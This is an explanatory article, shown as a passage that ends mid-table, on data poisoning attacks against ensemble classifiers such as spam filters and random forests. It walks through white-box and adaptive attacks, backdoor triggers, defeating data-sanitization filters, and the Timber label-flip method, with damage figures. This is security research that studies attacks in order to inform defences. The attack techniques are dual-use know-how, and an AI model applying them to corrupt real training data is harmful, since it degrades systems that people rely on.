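# Data poisoning of ensemble learners by an attacker who knows the learning algorithm

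## What is data poisoning, and how does an ensemble learn?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, removes or alters some of the examples a machine-learning system learns from, so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An ensemble is a model made up of many smaller models, its members, and an aggregation rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. Engineers use ensembles mainly because they tend to predict better than a single model. Researchers have also recommended them as protection against poisoning, reasoning that a few bad examples should not be able to sway most of the members. This reasoning is most convincing when the attacker does not know how the ensemble learns, because an attacker who does know can try to place the poison where it does the most damage.

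The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Poisoning takes place while the model is learning, whereas evasion happens after training, when the attacker disguises an input, such as a spam email with odd spellings, to get it past the model.

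### A filter that learns from labelled mail

Suppose a mail provider wants a filter that separates spam from legitimate mail. It collects old messages and labels each one "spam" or "legitimate". Many of the labels come from users, who press a button to report a message as spam or to rescue one that the filter wrongly marked as spam. The labelled messages are the training set, and each message with its label is a training example. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns the training set into a filter, using features of each message such as the words in it. The provider holds back some labelled messages from training to test the filter, and the share of them that the filter labels correctly is the test accuracy. Spam changes, so the provider repeats the process every week or so with fresh mail, which gives an attacker another chance each time to get examples into the training set.

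SpamBayes, an open-source filter, learns by counting words. For each word $w$ it takes the share of spam messages that contain the word, $s(w)$, and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, $h(w)$, and computes a raw spam score

$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}.$$

It then smooths these scores and combines those of the most indicative words to classify the message. For example, if a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones, the word's score is 0.2, which suggests a legitimate message. An attacker then sends 101 emails that all contain "invoice", and the provider correctly files them as spam. The word now occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.73, so it counts as evidence of spam even in invoices from real suppliers.

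Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to a whole dictionary in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Each of their attack emails contained either 98,568 English words or 90,000 words common in online newsgroups. With 101 such emails, 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that they thought most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the attack emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

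Those emails carried true labels, but attackers can also falsify labels through user reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes groups of spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", in at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. It gives no figure for how much the reports changed the filter, so the attempts are evidence that attackers try this method but little evidence of how well it works.

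### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker may change

An attacker may simply want the filter to be bad. Poisoning meant to lower accuracy in general is an availability attack, and the dictionary emails are an example. A targeted attack aims at the prediction on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer never to see a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and employees, and after the next retraining the bid goes to the spam folder. In their test of this focused attack, with 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing only 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. (They counted both of their attacks as attacks on availability, since both block legitimate mail. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues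 (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, keep the word for indiscriminate damage, which is the sense used here.)

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data. A spammer might add a few hundred messages that contain a meaningless phrase and are labeled "legitimate". If the filter learns the association, it will let through any later spam that contains the phrase. The attacker must therefore control both part of the training data and the later message, and NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires both.

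The attacker's goal affects how easily the attack can be detected. An availability attack usually causes a visible drop in test accuracy if the test labels are clean, but they may not be if they come from the same user reports as the training labels. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave test accuracy unchanged, because the held-back messages contain neither the rival's bid nor the secret phrase.

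The attacker may insert new examples, delete or modify existing ones, or flip labels, which means changing an example's label but not its features. Few attackers can do all of this. A spammer can insert messages by sending mail but does not choose their labels. A user with a report button can change labels, but only on mail he or she has received. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly sort attacks by what the attacker changes: only labels, only inputs (often called clean-label attacks), or both, with made-up examples included in the last group.

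The poisoning budget limits the number or share of examples the attacker may insert, delete or modify. If the clean training set has $n$ examples and the attacker inserts $p$, the poisoned share is $p/(n+p)$. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely considered shares above 20%, since an attacker can seldom control more than a small part of, say, the participants in a crowdsourcing project. Budgets from different papers may not be directly comparable, because researchers count changes differently. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) count a modified example as one deletion plus one insertion, so a budget of ten allows ten insertions but only five modifications. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) count insertions, deletions and modifications separately.

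### Three ways to build an ensemble

If a provider trained the same algorithm a hundred times on the same mail, it would get a hundred nearly identical filters, and a vote among them would add little. The members of an ensemble have to differ, so each one is usually trained on different data.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each member of the ensemble on its own random sample of messages from the training set. Every member votes on the label of a new message, and the label with the most votes wins. In the classic version, each sample is as large as the training set, and the provider draws with replacement, which means each message goes back into the pool after it is drawn. A sample therefore contains some messages more than once and others not at all. A random forest is bagging with decision trees as members and extra randomness in how each tree grows.

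The provider can also split the training set into separate parts and train one member on each. Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any example into a whole number. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by the number of parts. They made the assignment depend only on the example itself. If the provider assigned messages in order of arrival instead, one extra email at the start would shift every later message into a different part and so affect every member. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same member.

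*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a scheme called Finite Aggregation that relaxes the separation. The provider cuts the data into $kd$ small parts, sends each part to $d$ of $kd$ members, and lets all the members vote. With $k=25$ and $d=4$, each of the 100 members learns from about a twenty-fifth of the data, rather than the hundredth it would get under plain separation into 100 parts.

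Boosting trains the members one after another. Each new member is trained mainly to correct what the earlier ones still get wrong, so it depends on all of them. In the basic form of boosting, every member learns from the whole training set. The final prediction is usually a weighted sum of the members' outputs.

### Counting votes

Suppose eleven members vote on a message, seven for "spam" and four for "legitimate". The majority vote labels it spam. The vote margin, which is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up, is three. If an attacker changes one member's vote from "spam" to "legitimate", the count becomes six to five. The margin drops by two, to one, because the vote leaves one side and joins the other. Changing a second vote makes the count five to six, and the message reaches the inbox. If the original count had been nine to two, a margin of seven,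 the attacker would have needed to change four votes.

Switching a member's vote from the winning class to the runner-up narrows the margin by two, so an attacker has to switch at least half as many votes as the margin. Switching exactly half produces a tie, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule; Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in a fixed order. With three or more classes, an attacker can also move votes from a third class to the runner-up, but each of these narrows the margin by only one. The attacker therefore gains more by targeting members that vote for the winner.

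### Why voting was expected to dilute poison

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, proposed bagging as a defence. Statisticians already knew that bagging can reduce the influence of outliers, examples far from the rest of the data, especially when it samples the most outlying examples less often. Biggio and colleagues argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, so bagging should reduce their influence too. They tested this on a widely used spam filter and a detector of attacks on web servers, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

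Another argument for voting applies even when the poison looks normal. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that if the attacker controls few examples and each voter learns from only a subset of the data, the poison should have little influence on the majority. In the same year, Levine and Feizi turned this intuition into certificates for voters trained on separate parts of the data, and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) did so for bagging. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. NIST still lists voting ensembles among the mitigations for availability attacks.

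Both arguments depend on something the attacker partly controls, because whoever writes the poison decides how unusual it looks. The second argument also needs "a subset of the data" to be a small one, which it isn't in classic bagging. A single draw from 10,000 messages misses a given message with probability 0.9999, so 10,000 draws all miss it with probability $0.9999^{10000}$, about 0.37. Each message therefore ends up in the samples of roughly 63% of the members. If the training set contains 101 dictionary emails, each sample also contains about 101, so on average a member learns from data with the same proportion of poison as the full set. Since hardly any member escapes the poison altogether, any protection from this form of bagging has to come from the differences between samples.

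If each member draws only 100 messages from the same poisoned set, about 37% of the members get no dictionary email. If the provider instead splits the data into 1,000 separate parts, the 101 dictionary emails can reach at most 101 members, so at least 899 learn only from clean mail. However, each member then has only about ten messages, which is very little to train a spam filter on.

Chen and colleagues use "influence scope" to mean the set of ensemble members trained on a given example. For a training set of 10,000 messages and an ensemble of 100 members, the designs compare as follows.

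| Design | Members that see one given message |
|---|---|
| Bagging, samples of 10,000 | about 63 |
| Bagging, samples of 100 | about 1 on average; for some messages none, for others 3 or 4 |
| Separate parts | exactly 1 |
| Finite Aggregation with $k=25$, $d=4$ | at most 4 |
| Boosting, each member on the full training set | all 100 |

When an ensemble's members are trained independently, a poisoned message can change the votes only of members whose training data includes it, and even those may vote as before. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificates for members trained on separate parts of the data rely on this fact. Because each example reaches a bounded number of members, each poisoned example can change only a bounded number of votes.

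## What does it mean for an attacker to know the learning algorithm?

An attacker may know only some parts of a learning system. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, lists what an attacker may know as the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective function it minimises, and possibly the trained parameters and hyperparameters. Trained parameters are the numbers that training produces, such as each word's score in a spam filter. Hyperparameters are numbers the engineer chooses before training.

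With an ensemble there is more to know. Suppose the mail provider trains 100 filters on random samples of its mail and lets them vote. A spammer planning an attack would want to know:

- the training data, since the effect of one more "invoice" email depends on how many messages already contain the word;
- the features, because poison has no effect in a part of the message that the filter ignores;
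- the learning algorithm, for instance whether the members are decision trees or word counters, and whether they learn independently or one after another;
- the settings, such as the number of members and the size of each sample, which determine how many members an email is likely to reach;
- the random seed, or the hash function if the provider splits the data by formula, which determines which members it reaches;
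- the aggregation rule, which fixes how many votes have to change and who wins a tie;
- any defence, such as a step that discards odd-looking messages before training;
- the trained parameters.

The attacker writes the poison before the poisoned model is trained, so that model's parameters do not exist yet. The spammer may, however, have a copy of last week's filter. A spammer who knows everything else on the list can also train their own copy of next week's filter, with and without the poison, and compare the results. A spammer who knows everything except the seed can train many versions with different seeds and choose poison that works in most of them.

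An attacker can know a detail of the training process without being able to change it. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists control of the source code as a separate capability, and gives the example of an attacker who alters the random number generator. Such an attacker could set the seed, whereas a white-box attacker can at most read it.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

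Researchers usually shorten this list to a label such as "white-box", but they define the labels differently. Jagielski and colleagues, who poisoned linear regression, gave their white-box attacker the training data, the features, the algorithm and the trained parameters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied learners that update after every example, so their white-box attacker also knows the order of the examples, along with the settings and any defences. Vassilev and colleagues require a white-box attacker to have full knowledge of the system.

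| Item | Jagielski and colleagues, white-box | Wang and Chaudhuri, white-box | Vassilev and colleagues, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | known | known, with its order | known |
| Features | known | known as part of the data | implied by "full knowledge" |
| Algorithm | known | known | known (model architecture) |
| Settings | not listed | known | known |
| Seed or hash function | not listed | not listed | implied |
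| Aggregation rule | not listed | not listed | implied |
| Defence | not listed | known | known in adaptive attacks |
| Trained parameters | known | not listed, but computable | implied |

Papers differ more in how they label attackers who know less. Suppose a spammer knows the provider's features and learning algorithm but has only a private collection of mail to train on. Jagielski and colleagues call this a black-box attack. *Wild Patterns* classifies it as grey-box, as do Vassilev and colleagues, whose black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what queries reveal. If the spammer also has the provider's mail and the trained filter, and is unaware only of the defence, a step that discards odd messages, the attack meets every condition of Jagielski and colleagues' white-box attack. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still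 defines it as grey-box, because its white-box attacker knows the defence too.

It is safer to name what the attacker lacks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) distinguishes an attacker who lacks the data and collects similar data as a surrogate from one who has the data but lacks the algorithm and trains a surrogate learner on that data. The black-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lacks both and needs both surrogates, but still knows the features. An attacker targeting an ensemble will often lack the seed, which the standard lists of attacker knowledge omit.

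### A white-box attack need not be adaptive

An attacker may know about a defence and still run an attack that ignores it. Suppose a tester knows that the provider discards the oddest 5% of messages, but sends it the dictionary emails from 2008 unchanged. The filter might well discard them all, and the tester would have learned very little about what a determined spammer could do. An adaptive attacker would write emails designed to get past the discarding rule.

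*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defence later changes, the attack has to change too. Vassilev and colleagues include this in their definition of white-box, but I think it is useful to distinguish what the attacker knows (white-box) from how the attack was developed (adaptive). An attacker can also adapt with incomplete knowledge, for example by designing an attack to evade a known filter without having seen the training data.

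In Wang and Chaudhuri's poisoning experiments, attackers who exploited the order of the data stream were significantly more powerful than attackers who treated the stream as an unordered training set. Learners whose updates shrink quickly over time were easier to poison.

Most of the other evidence comes from evasion. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that the adaptation can't be automated. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that old attacks make poor tests because researchers tuned them against old defences, so they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. They see no reason to study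 an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a minimum test that a defence must pass. Their argument does not depend on when the attack takes place, so it should hold for poisoning as well, although we can't infer from these thirteen failures how often poisoning defences fail.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm comes from cryptography. In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) follows this idea through Claude Shannon's maxim that "the enemy knows the system" to modern cryptographers, who also assume that if some algorithm can break a system, the attacker will find it. Only the key has to stay secret, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called open design in their list of principles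 for computer security. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies their list to machine learning.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) applied the principle to poisoning early on. It assumes that the attacker knows which algorithm the defender uses and how it works, but notes that the training data and the learned model may be harder to get. They are not very hard to get for the paper's own detector of unusual network traffic, because an attacker who listens to the same application sees roughly the same harmless traffic that the detector learns from. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker knows the model exactly throughout the attack.

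The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract any of it by querying the system. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second test, since the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes a defence against evasion that relies on a secret key. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data and sees every output, but does not have the key.

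The provider of an ensemble could reasonably keep secret the seed that decides which messages go into which sample, because it can draw a new seed at each retraining. Whether an outsider can work out the seed depends on what the provider reveals, and publishing every member's vote reveals more than publishing only the winner. Levine and Feizi split the training data using the sum of pixel values, which would be a bad secret because it has no key, but their certificate does not rely on hiding it.

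Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a defender may rely on, and secrecy can still be useful. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes obscurity as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from obscurity as one measure among many. There are also proofs that hiding the training data can weaken an attacker.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

With full knowledge, poisoning becomes a mathematical problem with one optimisation inside another. In the form Jagielski and colleagues give it, with the poisoning budget written out,

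$$\max_{|D_p|\le p}\; W(D',\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\theta).$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training set, and $D_p$ is the set of at most $p$ poisoned examples that the attacker adds. The right-hand side describes the learner, which trains on both sets to find the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise its training loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. The left-hand side describes the attacker's goal, where $W$ measures the damage that $\theta^*$ does on a clean set of examples $D'$. In an availability attack, $D'$ is a general sample of data, and in a targeted attack it contains only the inputs the attacker cares about. The attacker can influence $\theta^*$ only through $D_p$. An attacker without the real training data substitutes other data for $D_{tr}$ and hopes that the solution also works against the real learner.

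For an ensemble of $T$ members, the learner's part becomes $T$ training runs,

$$\theta_t^* = A\big(S_t(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,r)\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,T,$$

where $A$ is the algorithm that trains one member, $S_t$ the rule that selects the data for member $t$, and $r$ the seed. $W$ then measures the damage after the vote. (In boosting, $S_t$ depends on the earlier members too.) An attacker who doesn't know $r$ can maximise the average of $W$ over possible seeds.

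The problem assumes that the defender commits first. Before choosing $D_p$, the attacker must be able to work out which model any given training set will produce, which is possible only if the algorithm, settings and defence are already fixed. The defender then sees the poisoned data but runs the procedure as planned. This fairly describes a provider that runs the same script every week. If an engineer looked at the new data and switched algorithms, the attacker would have planned against the wrong one. The assumption favours the attacker, who can respond to the defence without the defender changing it in return. A defender who draws the random seed after the data arrive has still committed to a procedure, but not to a particular outcome.

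Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, because each candidate $D_p$ requires a new training run and there are too many candidates to try. The damage done by any attack that researchers find is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible. If they find no attack, the learner may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

### Why gradient methods fail on trees

For many models, attackers search by gradient ascent. They compute how the damage would change if they nudged a feature $x$ of a poisoned example, move $x$ a little in the direction that increases the damage, and repeat. The effect of $x$ passes through the parameters, so by the chain rule

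$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial W}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x}\propto -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the poisoned example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This only works if the parameters shift smoothly as $x$ does. Labels don't: an email is spam or it isn't, so gradient attacks on classifiers typically fix the labels at the start and adjust only the features. The test error does not change smoothly either, since it counts mistakes, and Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with a smooth stand-in.

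Decision trees are worse because a small change in the training data can make the model itself change abruptly. Suppose a tree has a single split on the percentage of capital letters in a message. Three legitimate messages have 1, 2 and 3% capitals, and three spam messages have 6, 7 and 8%. The algorithm picks the split that leaves the two sides least mixed (by Gini impurity, a common measure) and puts it halfway between the neighbouring messages, at 4.5%. A spammer then gets a message with 7.5% capitals into the training set, labelled "legitimate". The split stays at 4.5%, and would also stay there if the message had 6.1, 7.4 or 9% capitals, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the spammer which way to change the message. But at 5.9%, the poisoned message falls below all the spam, so the tree can separate the two labels perfectly again. The split jumps to 5.95%, which lets spam with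 5% capitals through.

Smoothing the loss would not help here, because the jump comes from the choice of split. An attacker on trees has to try changes and measure their effects. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, do this greedily, and save time by retraining only part of the tree to estimate the damage from each change. They call theirs the first white-box poisoning attack on decision trees, although gradient attacks on other classifiers date back to 2012.

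### How an attack adapts to a defence

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) carried out a complete adaptive attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They attacked a single linear classifier (a support vector machine), not an ensemble. The defender used data sanitization, which discards suspicious examples before training. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set.

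Five filters were tested separately. One discarded examples far from the centre of their class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class centres. A third trained a model on all the data and discarded the examples it fitted worst. A fourth discarded examples far from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth discarded examples that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. An attack counted as successful only if it did substantial damage against all five, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender had chosen.

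In the optimisation problem, the defence appears as an extra condition,

$$D_p\subseteq F(D_{tr}\cup D_p),$$

where $F$ is the set of examples that the filter lets through. The poison appears on both sides because the defender fits the filter to data that already contain it. The two filters that use class centres are stable, since 3% of the data can't move a centre far, and the attacker can simply search among examples that pass them. The nearest-neighbour filter has the opposite weakness. A poisoned example with several near-copies has close neighbours, so it looks normal however far it lies from the real data. Crowding the poison together costs the attacker little: Koh and colleagues proved that for this kind of classifier, if the set of permitted examples is fixed and convex in each class, two distinct poisoned examples, one per class and repeated as often as needed, can produce any model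 that a more varied set of the same size could.

The filter that discards badly fitted examples was harder to handle, because what it discards depends on the model that the poison is meant to change. Koh and colleagues first chose a decoy, a set of parameters with high test error but a fairly good fit to the clean training data. They then looked for poisoned examples that the decoy would fit well and that would make the learner choose parameters close to it. If the attack works, the trained model also fits the poisoned examples well, so the filter does not discard them.

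The experiment used the Enron email collection, where 3% is about 124 messages added to 4,137. Training on clean data gave a test error of 2.9%. The errors below are the lowest for each attack across the five filters.

| Attack | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (gradient ascent, crowded poison) | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT (solves for poison that yields the decoy) | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
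| Min-max (adds badly fitted examples that suit the decoy) | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

Comparison with an older version of the min-max attack gives the clearest measure of the effect of adaptation. Koh and colleagues gave the older version their other improvements but not the decoy, and the filter for badly fitted examples held it to 10.0%. With the same knowledge and budget, the attack did more than twice as much damage when it used the decoy. On IMDB film reviews, the adaptive min-max attack raised the error from 11.9% to 29.2%.

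Adaptation did not succeed on every dataset. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the influence attack barely changed the test error, which agrees with earlier work showing that the two class-centre filters protect that dataset against any attack with such a small budget. On pictures of dogs and fish, the error rose from about 1% to 8%. The attacker controlled both features and labels in these tests, and Koh and colleagues found that an attack was much weaker if it could only flip the labels of existing examples and add them to the training set.

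Koh and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker was wrong about the learner. They varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, from a tenth to ten times the value that the attacker assumed. When it was a tenth of that value, the min-max attack still produced 22% error against the filter that measures distance from the class centre, while the influence attack produced less than 10%. They then had the defender train with a different loss function, or stop after one pass through the data. All the attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the filter for badly fitted examples cut the damage significantly, because the attacker had planned around a model that the defender never trained.

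## How can an attacker exploit the way a random forest grows its trees?

Gradients don't help in attacking trees, so Timber, the attack by Calzavara and colleagues, tests label flips by retraining. A flip changes a tree's structure only where it changes the outcome of the rule that decides how the tree splits its data. An attacker who knows this rule can work out in advance where that will happen, and Timber uses this to avoid much of the retraining.

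### How a tree picks a split

A decision tree classifies a message by applying yes-or-no tests, such as whether capital letters make up at most 4.5% of the text. Each test is called a split and is defined by a feature $f$ and a threshold $v$. Training begins with all the examples at the first node, the root. The algorithm goes through the candidate splits, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It stops when no split improves the separation or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. The final groups are the leaves, and each leaf predicts whichever label is more common in it.

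To rank the splits, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. Calzavara and colleagues use entropy, though they say the attack needs little change to work with Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of the examples in a group $D$ is positive (spam, say), the entropy of the group is

$$H(D) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when half the examples carry each label. The information gain of a split is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighting each side by its size:

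$$G(D,f,v)=H(D)-\left(\frac{|D_L|}{|D|}H(D_L)+\frac{|D_R|}{|D|}H(D_R)\right).$$

Here $D_L$ contains the examples whose value of $f$ is at most $v$, and $D_R$ contains the rest. The algorithm picks the split with the highest gain.

### What one flipped label does to a split

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the attack with a small node. Suppose it holds 11 messages, and the best split puts 4 spam and 1 legitimate message on the left and 2 spam and 4 legitimate messages on the right. The entropy is 0.99 for the whole node, 0.72 for the left side and 0.92 for the right, so the gain is

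$$0.99-\left(\tfrac{5}{11}\cdot 0.72+\tfrac{6}{11}\cdot 0.92\right)\approx 0.16.$$

An attacker who flips one label has four options.

| Label flipped | Left side (spam/legitimate) | Right side (spam/legitimate) | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam on the left | 3/2 | 2/4 | 0.05 |
| Legitimate on the left | 5/0 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
| Spam on the right | 4/1 | 1/5 | 0.31 |
| Legitimate on the right | 4/1 | 3/3 | 0.07 |

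Flipping any of the four spam messages on the left has the same effect on the gain. Each choice leaves three spam and two legitimate messages there, and the gain depends only on these counts. The attacker therefore needs four calculations per split, regardless of how many messages the node holds.

A flip that lowers the split's gain changes the tree only if another split then has a higher gain. Suppose a hypothetical alternative split divides the same 11 messages into 5 spam and 3 legitimate on its left and 1 spam and 2 legitimate on its right, for a gain of only 0.05. The effect of a flip then depends on which side of each split the message falls on.

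| Label flipped | Side of current split | Side of rival | Current gain | Rival's gain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | left | left | 0.05 | 0.02 | current |
| Spam | left | right | 0.05 | 0.30 | rival |
| Spam | right | left | 0.31 | 0.02 | current |
| Spam | right | right | 0.31 | 0.30 | current |
| Legitimate | left | left | 0.44 | 0.11 | current |
| Legitimate | left | right | 0.44 | 0.00 | current |
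| Legitimate | right | left | 0.07 | 0.11 | rival |
| Legitimate | right | right | 0.07 | 0.00 | current |

An example is stable at a node if flipping its label would not change the node's best split. Timber starts by assuming that every example is stable. It then compares the best split with each other candidate and rules out the examples whose flipped labels would make the algorithm choose that candidate instead. If two splits have equal gains, the algorithm chooses the one it examined first. These comparisons add little computation, because the training algorithm already computes the gain of every candidate split. It now computes up to five gains for each candidate instead of one.

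Flipping one label in a node of 11 messages can give a poor split a higher gain than a good one. If the node had 1,100 messages in the same proportions, flipping the label of one spam message on the left would lower the current split's gain by less than 0.002. Most examples are therefore stable near the root, where nodes are large, and become unstable only further down.

### Retraining only the affected part

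An attacker who can flip 10 of 1,000 labels has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of labels to choose from. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) avoids searching them all by using a greedy attack on linear classifiers. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the single flip that does the most damage, and repeats until reaching the maximum number of flips. The attack was tested on training sets of 100 examples. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, the same procedure on a decision tree could require training 2.5 million trees.

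Timber reduces the computation needed to test each label flip. The attacker trains a tree on the clean data and records which examples are stable at each node, meaning that flipping their labels would not change the split. To test a flip, the attacker follows the example down from the root to the first node where it is not stable, and rebuilds the tree from there. In an illustration by Calzavara and colleagues, the root splits 1,000 examples into groups of 400 and 600. If an example goes left and is stable at the root but not at the next node, the attacker retrains on only the 400 examples. If it is stable at every split it reaches, the attacker only has to update the leaf. Using fewer examples reduces training time more than proportionally, because in the worst case training time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of examples.

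After trying all the candidates, the attacker makes the most damaging flip permanent, trains a new tree on the altered data and starts again. Timber chooses the same flips as the slow greedy attack, so understanding the splitting rule only makes the attack faster. The damage comes from the greedy search, which needs the training data and a copy of the learner but no knowledge of how trees split.

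A second version, Timber with early stopping, accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy instead of searching for the most damaging one. The order of the trials therefore matters, so each example gets a score equal to the share of the training set held by the node where retraining would begin (0.4 in the illustration). The attacker tries the lowest scores first. The score reflects how much computation is needed to test a flip and doesn't directly measure the damage. However, this order favours small changes deep in the tree, which Calzavara and colleagues think produce steadier losses from round to round.

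### From one tree to a forest

The trees of a random forest grow independently, so the attacker can record the stable examples in each tree separately. An example's score for the forest is the average of its scores in the trees. If flipping its label would mean retraining on 4% of the data in one tree, 10% in another and 40% in a third, its score is 0.18. When the attacker has enough processors to retrain all the trees at once, the largest score, 0.40, is the better guide, because the trial takes as long as the slowest tree. The attacker cannot treat the trees separately in boosting, because each tree depends on the earlier ones.

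The attacker measures damage on the forest's combined prediction, so a label flip that ruins one tree achieves nothing if the majority vote stays the same. A flip that slightly alters several trees may change the result when the vote is close.

A forest also has randomness that a single tree lacks. *RandomForestClassifier* in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, considers only a random selection of features at each node, by default the square root of the total number. With 57 features, that is 7 per node. A split on any of the other 50 can't be chosen there, so whether an example is stable depends on which features are drawn, which the random seed determines. The attacker that Calzavara and colleagues describe knows the training data, the algorithm and the hyperparameters. They do not list the seed, which an attacker would need to predict the trees exactly. Without it, the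 attacker would have to test every flip on several forests, which would take several times as much computation.

### The damage on four datasets

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attack on four public tabular datasets. Musk2 has 6,598 descriptions of molecules, which the forest has to classify as musks or non-musks. Wine has 6,497 sets of measurements of wines, Spambase has 4,601 emails, and Breast-Cancer has 569 records of tumours. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and chose the forest with 2 to 15 trees that did best on clean data. The attacker could flip the labels of 1 to 10% of the training examples, all from one class.

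The running times below are for the full 10%, on a server using 16 parallel threads.

| Dataset | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

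Timber gains little speed on Wine. With early stopping, fewer than 30% of Wine's examples had an average score below 0.5, so most flips required retraining on at least half the data. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of examples scored below 0.5. Breast-Cancer is so small that the bookkeeping made the full version of Timber slower than the plain greedy attack.

To measure the damage, Calzavara and colleagues mainly used the F1 score, because accuracy can hide a great deal when one class is much larger than the other. For a spam filter, precision is the share of the messages it marks as spam that really are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that it catches. F1 combines the two,

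$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

and is high only if both are.

| Dataset | Trees | Clean F1 | F1 after Timber | F1 after early stopping | Accuracy, clean and after Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96, 0.88 |
| Wine | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99, 0.86 |
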